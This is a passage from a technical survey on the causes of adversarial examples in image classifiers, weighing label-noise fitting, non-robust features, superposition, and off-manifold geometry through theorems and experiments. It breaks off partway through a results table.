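The theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky holds for ReLU networks of any depth, as long as scaling all the weights by a number scales the output by a fixed power of that number. Frei and colleagues mention that Kunin and colleagues extended it to a broader family of networks in 2022. The fragility proofs cover only two-layer networks, because they use the formula for those networks' weights. In 2022 Vardi and colleagues named two open problems, which were extending the results to deeper networks and determining whether another optimization method might lead to robust solutions.

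The main evidence on deep networks here is therefore experimental. ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 behaved as the theory of merged sub-classes predicts, but it would take more than one comparison to show that the same mechanism was at work. The proofs also differ in how much they ask of the optimizer. The KKT results need gradient flow and a very long run, and feature averaging needs small starting weights. (Other theorems reach similar conclusions for two-layer networks on low-dimensional data.)

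### What label noise would add

None of these theorems depends on label noise. Vardi and colleagues allow arbitrary labels, and their bound depends on how many examples have each label, not on whether the labels are correct. In the perpendicular example, reversing a label changes the sign of one term in u but doesn't change the length of u, so the 3,333 points are just as easy to flip with random labels as with correct ones. The constructed network also fits random labels and still withstands a change of 50 at every training point.

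In the clustered setting, all labels are correct by definition. Frei and colleagues limit the size of the training set partly to keep noise out. With exponentially many examples, some inputs from one cluster would land near the centre of another with the opposite label, which amounts to label noise. They add that every useful guarantee at the time for nonlinear networks that fit noisy labels required fewer examples than dimensions.

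So training can produce a fragile network even without label noise. Noise could still make the network more fragile, and a calculation for the linear maximum-margin classifier suggests by how much. The calculation assumes 1,000 training examples in 10,000 dimensions, drawn from ten clusters with perpendicular centres of length 100 and scatter of variance 1 in every dimension. With clean labels, the boundary is about 31 from a typical new input. If 100 of the labels are wrong, the classifier has to use the scatter of each mislabelled example to fit them, which lengthens its weight vector about sixfold. The distance to the boundary falls to about 4, although the classifier still misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000 new inputs when nobody attacks it.

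A ReLU network could avoid nearly all of this extra harm. It could use one neuron per cluster and one more for each wrong label, with a threshold high enough that only inputs very close to the mislabelled example activate it. Such a network fits all 1,000 labels and withstands changes of about 30. So in this example, the drop from 31 to 4 requires both the wrong labels and a classifier that fits them as the linear one does. Frei and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover noisy clusters, so it leaves open whether a trained ReLU network would resemble this robust network or the linear classifier.

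## Are adversarial examples caused by real but fragile patterns in the data?

A faint pattern in a photograph can help predict its label even if no person can see the pattern. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use the pattern, which an attacker can then reverse without visibly changing the photograph. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise in this way. On their account, the network is vulnerable because of something it learned correctly, not because it memorized errors, as the noise-fitting explanation holds.

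### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y·f(x) ] > 0

It is a robust feature if it still tends to agree after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

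E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct class on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make small changes to those inputs so that, on average, the feature points to the wrong class.

Suppose each input has two independent, normally distributed coordinates. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The second coordinate predicts the class better because its averages are five standard deviations from zero, while the first coordinate's are only two. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 250. It misclassifies fewer than one in ten million inputs, but an attacker who can move an input by 0.2 fools it almost every time. A classifier that ignores the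 second coordinate is right 97.7% of the time without an attack and 94.5% of the time with one.

Every label in this example is correct and the weights come from the true distribution, so neither noise nor a shortage of data contributes to the vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a more general version with two Gaussian classes. The attacker's budget is set in Euclidean distance, while the best classifier measures each change relative to how much the data usually vary in that direction. They prove that the classifier's vulnerability depends on the mismatch between these two measures, and that adversarial training blends them.

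### Training on images without the fragile features

Nobody can delete features from a photograph by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to choose which ones to keep. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training photograph, such as one of a frog, they picked a different training photograph at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as the frog in the network's second-to-last layer. They then gave the adjusted image the frog's label. Features the robust network doesn't use came from the unrelated photograph, so they should no longer predict the label.

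This gave them a "robust dataset". They made a "non-robust dataset" by the same procedure from an ordinarily trained network. Then they trained new networks on each in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and tested them on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack of 0.25 | ℓ2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
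| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget. The labels were still the original CIFAR-10 ones, with any errors they contain, and the training method was ordinary. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) therefore call the robust dataset a counterexample to any claim that gradient descent or overparameterization makes networks fragile on every dataset.

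The gain is only partial, however. Adversarial training on the original images did far better, and a different kind of attack could have lowered the figures for the robust dataset. When Ilyas and colleagues tried up to 2,500 attack steps and a second attack method, accuracy fell by no more than two points. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt such datasets and tested the trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. They measured a robust accuracy of 18.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.9%, and 12.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which permits changes of ℓ2 length up to 0.87. Removing fragile features from the images, at least by this method, leaves the networks with much of their vulnerability to attack.

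### Training on relabelled attacks

Ilyas and colleagues designed their better-known experiment to find out whether perturbations contain information about classes. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image and add a small perturbation that makes the network answer with that class. On CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 budget was 0.5.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
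4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. In the random-target version, the target is unrelated to the visible object. In the shifted-target version, each target is the class after the original one, so the visible object is consistently paired with the wrong label. The experiment also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups animal photographs into nine classes, with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

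| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either dataset, so the actual accuracies mean that the perturbations moved the images along directions that do distinguish the classes. If the original network had been sensitive to those directions only because it had fitted wrong labels, perturbations along them would still fool it, and a new network could learn to recognize them. But they would have no connection with the classes of new photographs, so the new network would do no better than guessing on ordinary test images, and worse if it had also learned the shifted labels from the visible objects.

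On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the shifted-target network gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the next class, the label that the visible objects had in training, only 16.2% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations made to fool an adversarially trained network. The new network gave the true class 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5% of the time. Perturbations of this size against a robust network evidently carry too little class information to outweigh the visible objects.

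The experiment also suggests why attacks made for one network often fool others. If a pattern belongs to the data, networks trained on separate samples can all learn it. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-target images, made by attacking a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also the ones that, when trained normally, were most often fooled by attacks on the ResNet-50.

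### Objections from the Distill exchange

The journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies, in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) proposes that the random-target network may have learned from ordinary, robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random targets make the feature useless for predicting the new labels, but an attack that shifts it by 0.1 towards the target gives it a slight correlation with those labels, and a network could learn the robust feature from that correlation.

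Goh attributes at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to such leakage. But leakage can't account for the 43.7% accuracy in the shifted-target version, because the robust features there strongly predict the wrong class and a small perturbation can't reverse them.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial perturbations need not contain class information. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target and ten more from different random starts. His attack changes an image to push the target network towards a wrong class and the other ten towards the right one, so the perturbation mostly exploits weaknesses specific to the target. He compared this attack with an ordinary gradient attack, using perturbation limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm and 2.5 in ℓ2 norm.

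| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | True class after shifted-target training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

His perturbations fooled the target network almost every time, but they hardly ever transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true classes. Every network therefore has weaknesses that useful features don't explain. Memorized labels don't obviously explain them either, because all the networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 labels. The random starting weights are a more likely source of the differences between networks.

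The ordinary ℓ∞ attack also gives a weaker version of the original result. The new network predicted the true class for 23.7% of test images and the shifted class for 40.4%. So perturbations carry class information under both budgets, but networks don't always rely on it more than on the visible content.

Nakkiran's other example is consistent with the noise-fitting explanation. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier withstands any ℓ∞ change below 0.9, so the data contain no fragile pattern worth learning. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. An ℓ∞ change of 0.01 then changed the network's prediction for almost every test image, although the network had been robust after one pass through the data.

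The pixel noise puts a typical test image about 0.19 from the nearest mislabelled image of its own colour, so the attacker couldn't move the test image onto the mislabelled one. Fitting the wrong labels must have changed the network's predictions far from the mislabelled examples, as in Sanyal and colleagues' experiment with two digits. Engstrom and colleagues point out that ordinary networks don't become fragile on Nakkiran's images without label noise or overfitting.

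They accept both of Nakkiran's findings and say they never meant to rule out such causes. They claim that fixing a model's errors won't remove adversarial examples as long as useful but fragile features remain. They also see the failed transfer as support for their view, since the attacks that carry no class information are the ones that don't transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes up the distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in one network's weights without directly using non-robust features.

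Two commenters question what counts as a feature. Nakkiran considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for any robust feature one can invent a fragile function that agrees with it on all real data. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features in this sense. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) constructs one by adding a useless, fragile function to a useful, robust one. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows such constructions, but reply that the experiment rules them out, because an attack on Goh's composite feature would reverse only its useless part, and a network trained on the relabelled images would then fail on ordinary ones.

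Eric Wallace's comment discusses distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. Wallace reports that networks can learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data too, and can even learn to recognize digits from pictures of clothing. Engstrom and colleagues respond with the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on that label can learn the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. They accept that training on relabelled adversarial examples passes features from one network to another, but say this can yield good test accuracy only if the features are useful.

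Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer trained networks on only the fine-grained, high-frequency part of each image, which looks meaningless to people, and the networks still learned to classify the images. This supports the idea that photographs contain predictive patterns people don't notice, but it doesn't show that small attacks exploit those patterns.

### Useful for what?

Li, Wang and colleagues counter that a pattern may predict labels without being a real feature of the objects. They compare such a pattern to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network associates it with a class. They argue that a real feature should also help networks that learn without labels.

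They tested this with three such methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise. They trained networks on robust and non-robust datasets built using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy they got when they used the same training method on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of these ratios across the three methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one.

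"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a way of training. The result doesn't quite establish this, because the test favours visible content. An image in the non-robust dataset mostly looks like the unrelated photograph it started from, and only a faint pattern connects it with its label. A method that trains without labels is much more likely to represent the photograph than the pattern. The linear classifier must then predict the label from a representation that mostly describes something else. Features can therefore be highly informative about the class and still do badly in this test.

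Their transfer experiments avoid this difficulty. They took networks trained on ordinary images by each method, attacked each network, and tested the attacked images on the other networks. Attacks transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when both networks were ResNet-50s. If the data alone determined which fragile patterns a network learns, we would expect more transfer. So the training objective also influences which ones it learns.

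### Why perturbations contain training data

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical understanding of learning from adversarial perturbations*, explain the relabelling experiment by the way gradient steps build a network's weights out of its training inputs. A perturbation computed from those weights therefore contains directions from the training data, and a new network can learn from them.

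The KKT formula for two-layer ReLU networks gives a neuron's incoming weights wⱼ as its outgoing weight vⱼ times a label-weighted sum of training inputs. An attacker raises the output fastest by moving the input along the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the active neurons. Substituting the formula for wⱼ turns vⱼ into vⱼ², which can't be negative, so the attack direction is a weighted sum of positive training examples minus a weighted sum of negative ones, even though it looks like noise.

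A calculation shows how a second classifier learns from this. Suppose the data form 100 clusters, each with one of two labels, whose centres are perpendicular vectors of length 10, and scatter within clusters is ignored. If a linear classifier's weight vector is the sum of its training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, it points along the label-weighted sum of the centres. Every input is then only 1 unit from the decision boundary, so a perturbation of length 1.5 along this direction can give any input either label.

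Now perturb 100 inputs from each cluster towards random targets, relabel them, and train a second classifier of the same kind. On an ordinary input, its score has two parts:

- The 10,000 perturbations all reinforce one another, because each points towards its own new label. They contribute 15,000 towards the correct class.
- The visible parts of the inputs have random labels, which mostly cancel. They contribute about 1,000 in one direction or the other.

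The second classifier therefore classifies ordinary inputs from every cluster correctly, although its training labels were unrelated to the visible content. If every label is reversed instead, the visible parts contribute 10,000 towards the wrong class, but the perturbations still outweigh them by 5,000. This happens whenever the perturbations are longer than 1, which is also the length the attacker needs to fool the original classifier.

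The shared direction, like the one in Frei and colleagues' theorem, is a useful but fragile feature. The same data also allow a classifier that treats each cluster separately and withstands changes of about 7. The network depends on the fragile feature in the data because of the training method's implicit bias. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves a related result for certain two-class data. Two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent learn features that predict new inputs well but are fragile, so a lack of training examples can't explain the fragility.

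The calculation also distinguishes learned features from memorized noise. If each of the 100 clusters were a single training point with a random label, the perturbations would encode the memorized labels. The second classifier would reproduce those labels on the original 100 points but do no better than chance on new inputs. If a classifier can learn from perturbations, they contain something the first network learned, and good accuracy on new photographs shows that this was useful.

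### Features that share directions inside a network

A network often represents more features than it has dimensions in which to represent them. Their directions then can't all be perpendicular, and researchers call this arrangement superposition. If aⱼ is the strength of feature j and vⱼ is the unit vector that represents it, the network's reading of that feature is

aⱼ + sum over other features i of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

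The contributions of other features add up to interference, which stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. An attacker can increase it by activating many features slightly and making all their contributions point the same way.

Suppose 1,001 features share about 91 dimensions, so any two of their directions typically overlap by about 0.1. Five other features at full strength then shift a target feature's reading by about 0.2. An attacker who can set each feature separately can raise that reading by 1 with a change of length 1 to the target feature alone. Spreading a change of the same length over all the features raises it by √(1 + 1,000 × 0.01), or about 3.3.

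In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism on an artificial task with no label noise. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence, so they could recompute the right answer after every attack. They passed the inputs through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Standard gradient attacks found almost the same perturbations as the theory predicted, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

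They also used the task to study transfer, where an attack made for one network also fools another. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence was correlated within pairs of classes, 33% transferred. When correlations across all the classes fixed the arrangement almost completely, 98% transferred. So the structure of the data can give separately trained networks the same weaknesses without any memorized errors.

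The evidence from photographs is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained image networks called vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final classification. They measured how strongly each attack pushed the image towards classes other than its source and target, and compared this with the overlaps between class directions in the final layer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. But the two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. In a network without a narrow layer, strengthening weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

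These correlations show that class overlaps help determine the form of an attack, but not how much of the network's fragility the overlaps cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes a similar criticism and notes that the measurements concern the final layer, not features recovered from inside the network. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for fragility, not that it is necessary.

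In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) say superposition could be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and usually made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. There were exceptions, including a drop in vulnerability when features formed opposite pairs, so vulnerability doesn't depend only on the amount of superposition.

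For real images, they compared ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to try to rebuild each network's activations from a few active features at a time. This worked better for the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. This measure is indirect, and they could not change superposition in a real network to see whether robustness changed too.

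Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of patterns in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that, because of superposition, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. Gorton and Lewis also use superposition to explain the relabelling experiment. They say that perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features, and that a new network can learn from these combinations even if no single feature is fragile by itself.

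### How the predictions differ from those of fitted noise

The feature account and the noise-fitting explanation make different predictions:

| Situation | If fitted noise is the cause | If useful, fragile features are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| All labels are correct | Networks are robust | Networks are fragile if the data contain such features |
| Networks train on separate samples | Attacks transfer little | Attacks transfer often |
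| A new network trains on relabelled attacks | It does no better than guessing on ordinary images | It does much better than guessing |
| Someone removes the mislabelled examples | Robustness improves greatly | Robustness changes little |

Each explanation is supported by an example with clean data. Nakkiran's black and white images have no fragile features, and networks stay robust on them without noise. Stevinson and colleagues' task has no wrong labels, yet their compressed networks are fragile. Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres fit neither explanation neatly, because the labels were correct and the errors came from coefficients that were wrong because the training set was limited.

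When adversarial examples transfer between networks, this supports the idea that they come from real patterns in the data, but only if the networks were trained on different data. Nakkiran's networks all trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, so the 52% and 82% transfer rates of ordinary attacks could in principle reflect wrong labels that all the networks had memorized. Goodfellow and colleagues described transfer between networks trained on different subsets of the data, which is harder to explain by fitted noise.

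There is less direct evidence about the effect of removing mislabelled examples. Sanyal and colleagues report that clean labels alone don't make a network robust, as the feature account predicts, and Ilyas and colleagues improved robustness by changing the images and keeping the labels. But none of the relabelling experiments varied the number of wrong labels in the first network's training set. A researcher could train one network on cleaned CIFAR-10 labels and another on the same images with a tenth of the labels flipped, then use each to make relabelled attacks. If the flipped labels make the second network more fragile by adding directions unrelated to the classes, the perturbations that fool it should be shorter, and a new network trained on its relabelled attacks should learn less about ordinary photographs.

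## Are adversarial examples caused by the directions in which the data do not vary?

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. If you choose every pixel at random, you almost always get static. Real data lie on or near a lower-dimensional set, which researchers call the data manifold. Some small changes to a photograph of a cat, such as a slight turn of the cat's head, keep the image on the manifold. Many more, such as adding faint static, move it off.

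Training compares a network's outputs with the labels only at the training inputs. Two networks that agree on all real images therefore get the same training loss, even if they behave differently on other inputs. Away from the data manifold, the output depends on the architecture, the starting weights and how training extends the function beyond the data. An attacker can submit any image, so they can look for errors off the manifold.

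Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, measured how many directions account for most of the variance in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, but 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. The other 2,856 directions account for the remaining 5%, so their average variance is about 1/250 that of the first 216. MNIST images have 784 dimensions, and 153 directions account for 95% of the variance.

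### A tilted boundary

Suppose the first coordinate of an input is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the second varies by only about 0.01 around zero in both. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has its boundary 1 away from each class. A classifier with weights of 1 and 10 is just as accurate, because the second coordinate usually changes its score by only 0.1. But its boundary is only 0.1 away from each class, and an attacker can cross it by changing almost nothing but the second coordinate.

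Tanay and Griffin proposed this mechanism in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argue that adversarial examples exist when the class boundary lies close to the manifold of sampled data. They offer this to replace Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, which they find formally unconvincing. They also object that linear models are robust on some classes of images, and that the perturbations that fool logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s look very different from those that fool GoogLeNet. The two-coordinate example supports their view, since both classifiers are linear and only the tilted one is fragile.

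Tanay and Griffin link the amount of tilt to regularization. With a very strong penalty on the weights, a linear classifier approaches the rule that assigns each input to the class with the nearest average, and adversarial examples are as weak as they can be. If the penalty is very weak, the classifier overfits the training data by tilting. In the earlier linear example, fitting noise put weight on a million faint directions, which is a tilt of this kind.

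But a boundary can tilt for other reasons, so the tilt alone does not establish its cause. If the second coordinate differed slightly between the classes, the most accurate classifier would have a tilted boundary because it would use that difference, as in Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile features.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. This would explain why, in the paper's experiments, training against stronger attacks brought adversarial examples closer to the image manifold.

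### A boundary that clings to the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how a nonlinear network could arrive at such a boundary. In a fast first phase, "clinging", training moves the boundary very close to the data manifold. In a slower second phase, "dimpling", training bends the boundary slightly so that it passes just below the examples of one class and just above those of the other.

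"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" compares the decision boundary to a thin metal sheet. If the sheet starts well above the data, training hammers it down wherever an example is on the wrong side and leaves it alone elsewhere. If it starts below, training hammers it up. Either way, it ends up near the data. The network can then separate neighbouring examples of opposite classes with shallow dimples in the boundary, provided its output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the data manifold. This steepness also lets an attacker change the predicted label with a tiny step in that direction.

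Shamir and colleagues observed this in two-layer networks trained on points along a line in a plane and on points in a plane in three-dimensional space. The boundary moved very close to the data in the first few passes and developed dimples later. They report that experiments on natural images also support the model.

The model explains why perturbations look like static rather than the target class. A step perpendicular to the manifold doesn't lead towards real images of any class. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically changes each value by about 0.018.

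It also gives a geometric interpretation of the relabelling experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on attacked images with the attacker's target labels. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance ε below the cats and ε above the dogs. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and each dog up by 2ε. The second network is trained to label the lowered cats "dog" and the raised dogs "cat", so its boundary must run above the lowered cats and below the raised dogs. If it also leaves a gap of ε, its boundary matches the first network's, and it classifies the original images correctly.

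Nakkiran's attacks are hard to reconcile with this reading. They moved images across the target network's boundary almost every time, so a second network trained on these images should have learned the true classes, but it learned nothing about them. Transfer between networks is also harder to explain for photographs than in the three-dimensional picture. A plane in three dimensions has only one perpendicular direction, so all networks trained on data in that plane must use the same one. Photographs have thousands of low-variance directions, and the model does not explain why separate networks would become steep along the same ones.

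### Weights that training never moves

Melamed and colleagues proved part of this picture for data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. They study a two-layer ReLU network and train only the incoming weights wᵢ of its neurons. Each training step changes them by

step size × (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cᵣxᵣ)

where x₁ to xᵣ are the training inputs. The numbers c depend on the labels, the network's current outputs and whether the neuron is active. Every update is thus a sum of multiples of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a subspace, so does every update, and the part of wᵢ outside the subspace keeps its random starting value, however long training lasts.

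Say that the inputs have d dimensions, that ℓ of them lie outside the data subspace, and that the network has m neurons, of which k are active at a given input. With standard starting weights, the part of each neuron's weights outside the subspace has a squared length of about ℓ/d. These leftover parts point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up. The slope of the output in directions outside the subspace is then about √(kℓ/(md)). Melamed and colleagues prove that it is at least

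√( kℓ / (2md) )

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the neurons are active and half the dimensions lie outside the subspace, the slope is about 0.5. The labels and the number of training examples don't appear in the formula, so clean labels and more data of the same kind would not help.

A slope of 0.5 is large for inputs of length √d. In 10,000 dimensions, the inputs have length 100, and an output of 5 would fall to zero after a step of about 10 if the slope stayed constant. It may not stay constant, so a second theorem constructs a perturbation that is certain to work with high probability. Its length is at most

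8√2 × |output| × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active neurons that push the output towards the other label. This theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). Even if nearly all of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions lay outside the subspace, that would allow only eight neurons. The theorem on slopes has no such limit on width.

The direction of the perturbation is the sum of the leftover weights of the neurons with negative outgoing weights, minus the sum for those with positive ones. It is the same for every input in the subspace, apart from its sign, so one pattern can fool the network on many inputs. But it depends only on the starting weights, so a second network with a different random start would have a nearly perpendicular direction, even if it trained on the same data. Leftover weights therefore can't explain why attacks transfer between networks, though they could help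 explain attacks like Nakkiran's, which fool only one network.

Melamed and colleagues show two ways to make the network more robust in these directions. One is to start with smaller weights. If the starting weights are a tenth as large, so is the leftover slope, while training still builds up the slope needed inside the subspace. The other is ℓ2 regularization, the same penalty as in ridge regression, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Training on the data counteracts this shrinkage only inside the subspace, so the leftover slope outside it decays. If the penalty removes 0.01% of a weight per step, less than 1% of the leftover remains after 50,000 steps. Their experiments suggest that both methods may also work in deeper networks.

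Neither remedy protects against attacks inside the subspace. The perturbations in the theorems of Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues are sums of training inputs or cluster centres, so they lie within the span of the data. Image classifiers are also commonly trained with an ℓ2 penalty and remain fragile, which suggests that weights left over from initialization are not the main cause.

### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

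Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold, but also found others that stay on it. Several proposed defences project each input back onto the manifold before classifying it. This could work against examples that leave the manifold, but it would not change those that stay on it.

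To search for on-manifold adversarial examples, an attacker needs a description of the manifold. When the exact manifold is unknown, a generative model can approximate it. This model turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and the attacker changes those numbers instead of the pixels. Stutz and colleagues found that robustness to the resulting examples is closely related to accuracy on new images, and that training on them improves that accuracy. On-manifold adversarial examples therefore seem to be ordinary mistakes found by deliberate search.

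Gilmer and colleagues' search on the concentric spheres gives clearer evidence, because the manifold is known exactly and the search found errors without leaving it. That manifold has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space. Fragility therefore does not require directions in which the data do not vary. Ordinary attacks on image classifiers do leave the manifold, however, so the evidence on them still favours the off-manifold account.

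### How much of image space does a network assign to a class?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object that the off-manifold account can't be complete if some adversarial examples stay on the manifold. They look instead at the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that this set extends in so many directions that every image is close to it.

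To sample the set, they start from static and adjust the pixels until the network's confidence in the class passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Here D is the number of input dimensions and each λ is the samples' variance along one principal direction. The ratio equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and equals D if every direction has the same variance.

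| Images | Participation ratio | Input dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Images a standard network assigns to that class | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| The same for the most robust networks tested | about 250 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Images a standard ResNet-50 assigns to that class | over 130,000 | 150,528 |
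| Images CLIP matches to a given description | over 135,000 | 150,528 |

For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of 0.6 between image and text, about twice the usual value for a real photograph and a short description. The samples looked like static. A string of random letters gave about the same ratio as "a photo of a bedroom". This is direct evidence that training barely constrains how a network behaves on inputs far from real images.

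They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, and their class regions were further from static. In the most robust networks, a few classes had ratios of about 80 to 140, and some samples from those classes were recognizable as a deer, a dog or a horse. But the relation is loose. One network had a robust accuracy of 43% even though the ratio for its frog class was 3,016, close to the maximum.

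The samples started as static, and a slight change to static is enough to make a standard network confident, so they stay almost identical to their starting images. Their ratio of 3,060 is close to the measured ratio of about 3,063 that a million images of pure static would give. For standard networks, a high ratio therefore mostly reflects how close the class region lies to random images, so it can't also explain that closeness.

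The 90% threshold complicates the comparison between networks. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, while robust ones are typically 60 to 70% confident even when they are right. A robust network must therefore be far more confident than usual for an image to count as part of a class region, and this alone could make its class regions smaller and more distant.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because it counts every image the network classifies as a cat but, for people, only real photographs of cats. People would also recognize a cat in a photograph with faint static added, and the set of such images extends in all 3,072 directions.

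Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a calculation. They replace the class region with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random among D. Its expected squared distance from a random image is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of its radii. For CIFAR-10, this falls from about 500 to about 50 as d rises to 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest change that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows. High dimension brings the region closer in this model, but not close enough to account for adversarial examples on CIFAR-10.

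### The boundary around a photograph

Static is far from any photograph, so measurements that start from real images are more relevant to attacks. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label of a CIFAR-10 image. They then repeatedly searched for the shortest one perpendicular to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions for each of 100 test images.

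The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks when the attacker may use only the first or only the tenth of these directions. One network was adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| ℓ2 length | Ordinary training, 1st / 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st / 10th direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% / 95.3% | 90.8% / 90.8% |
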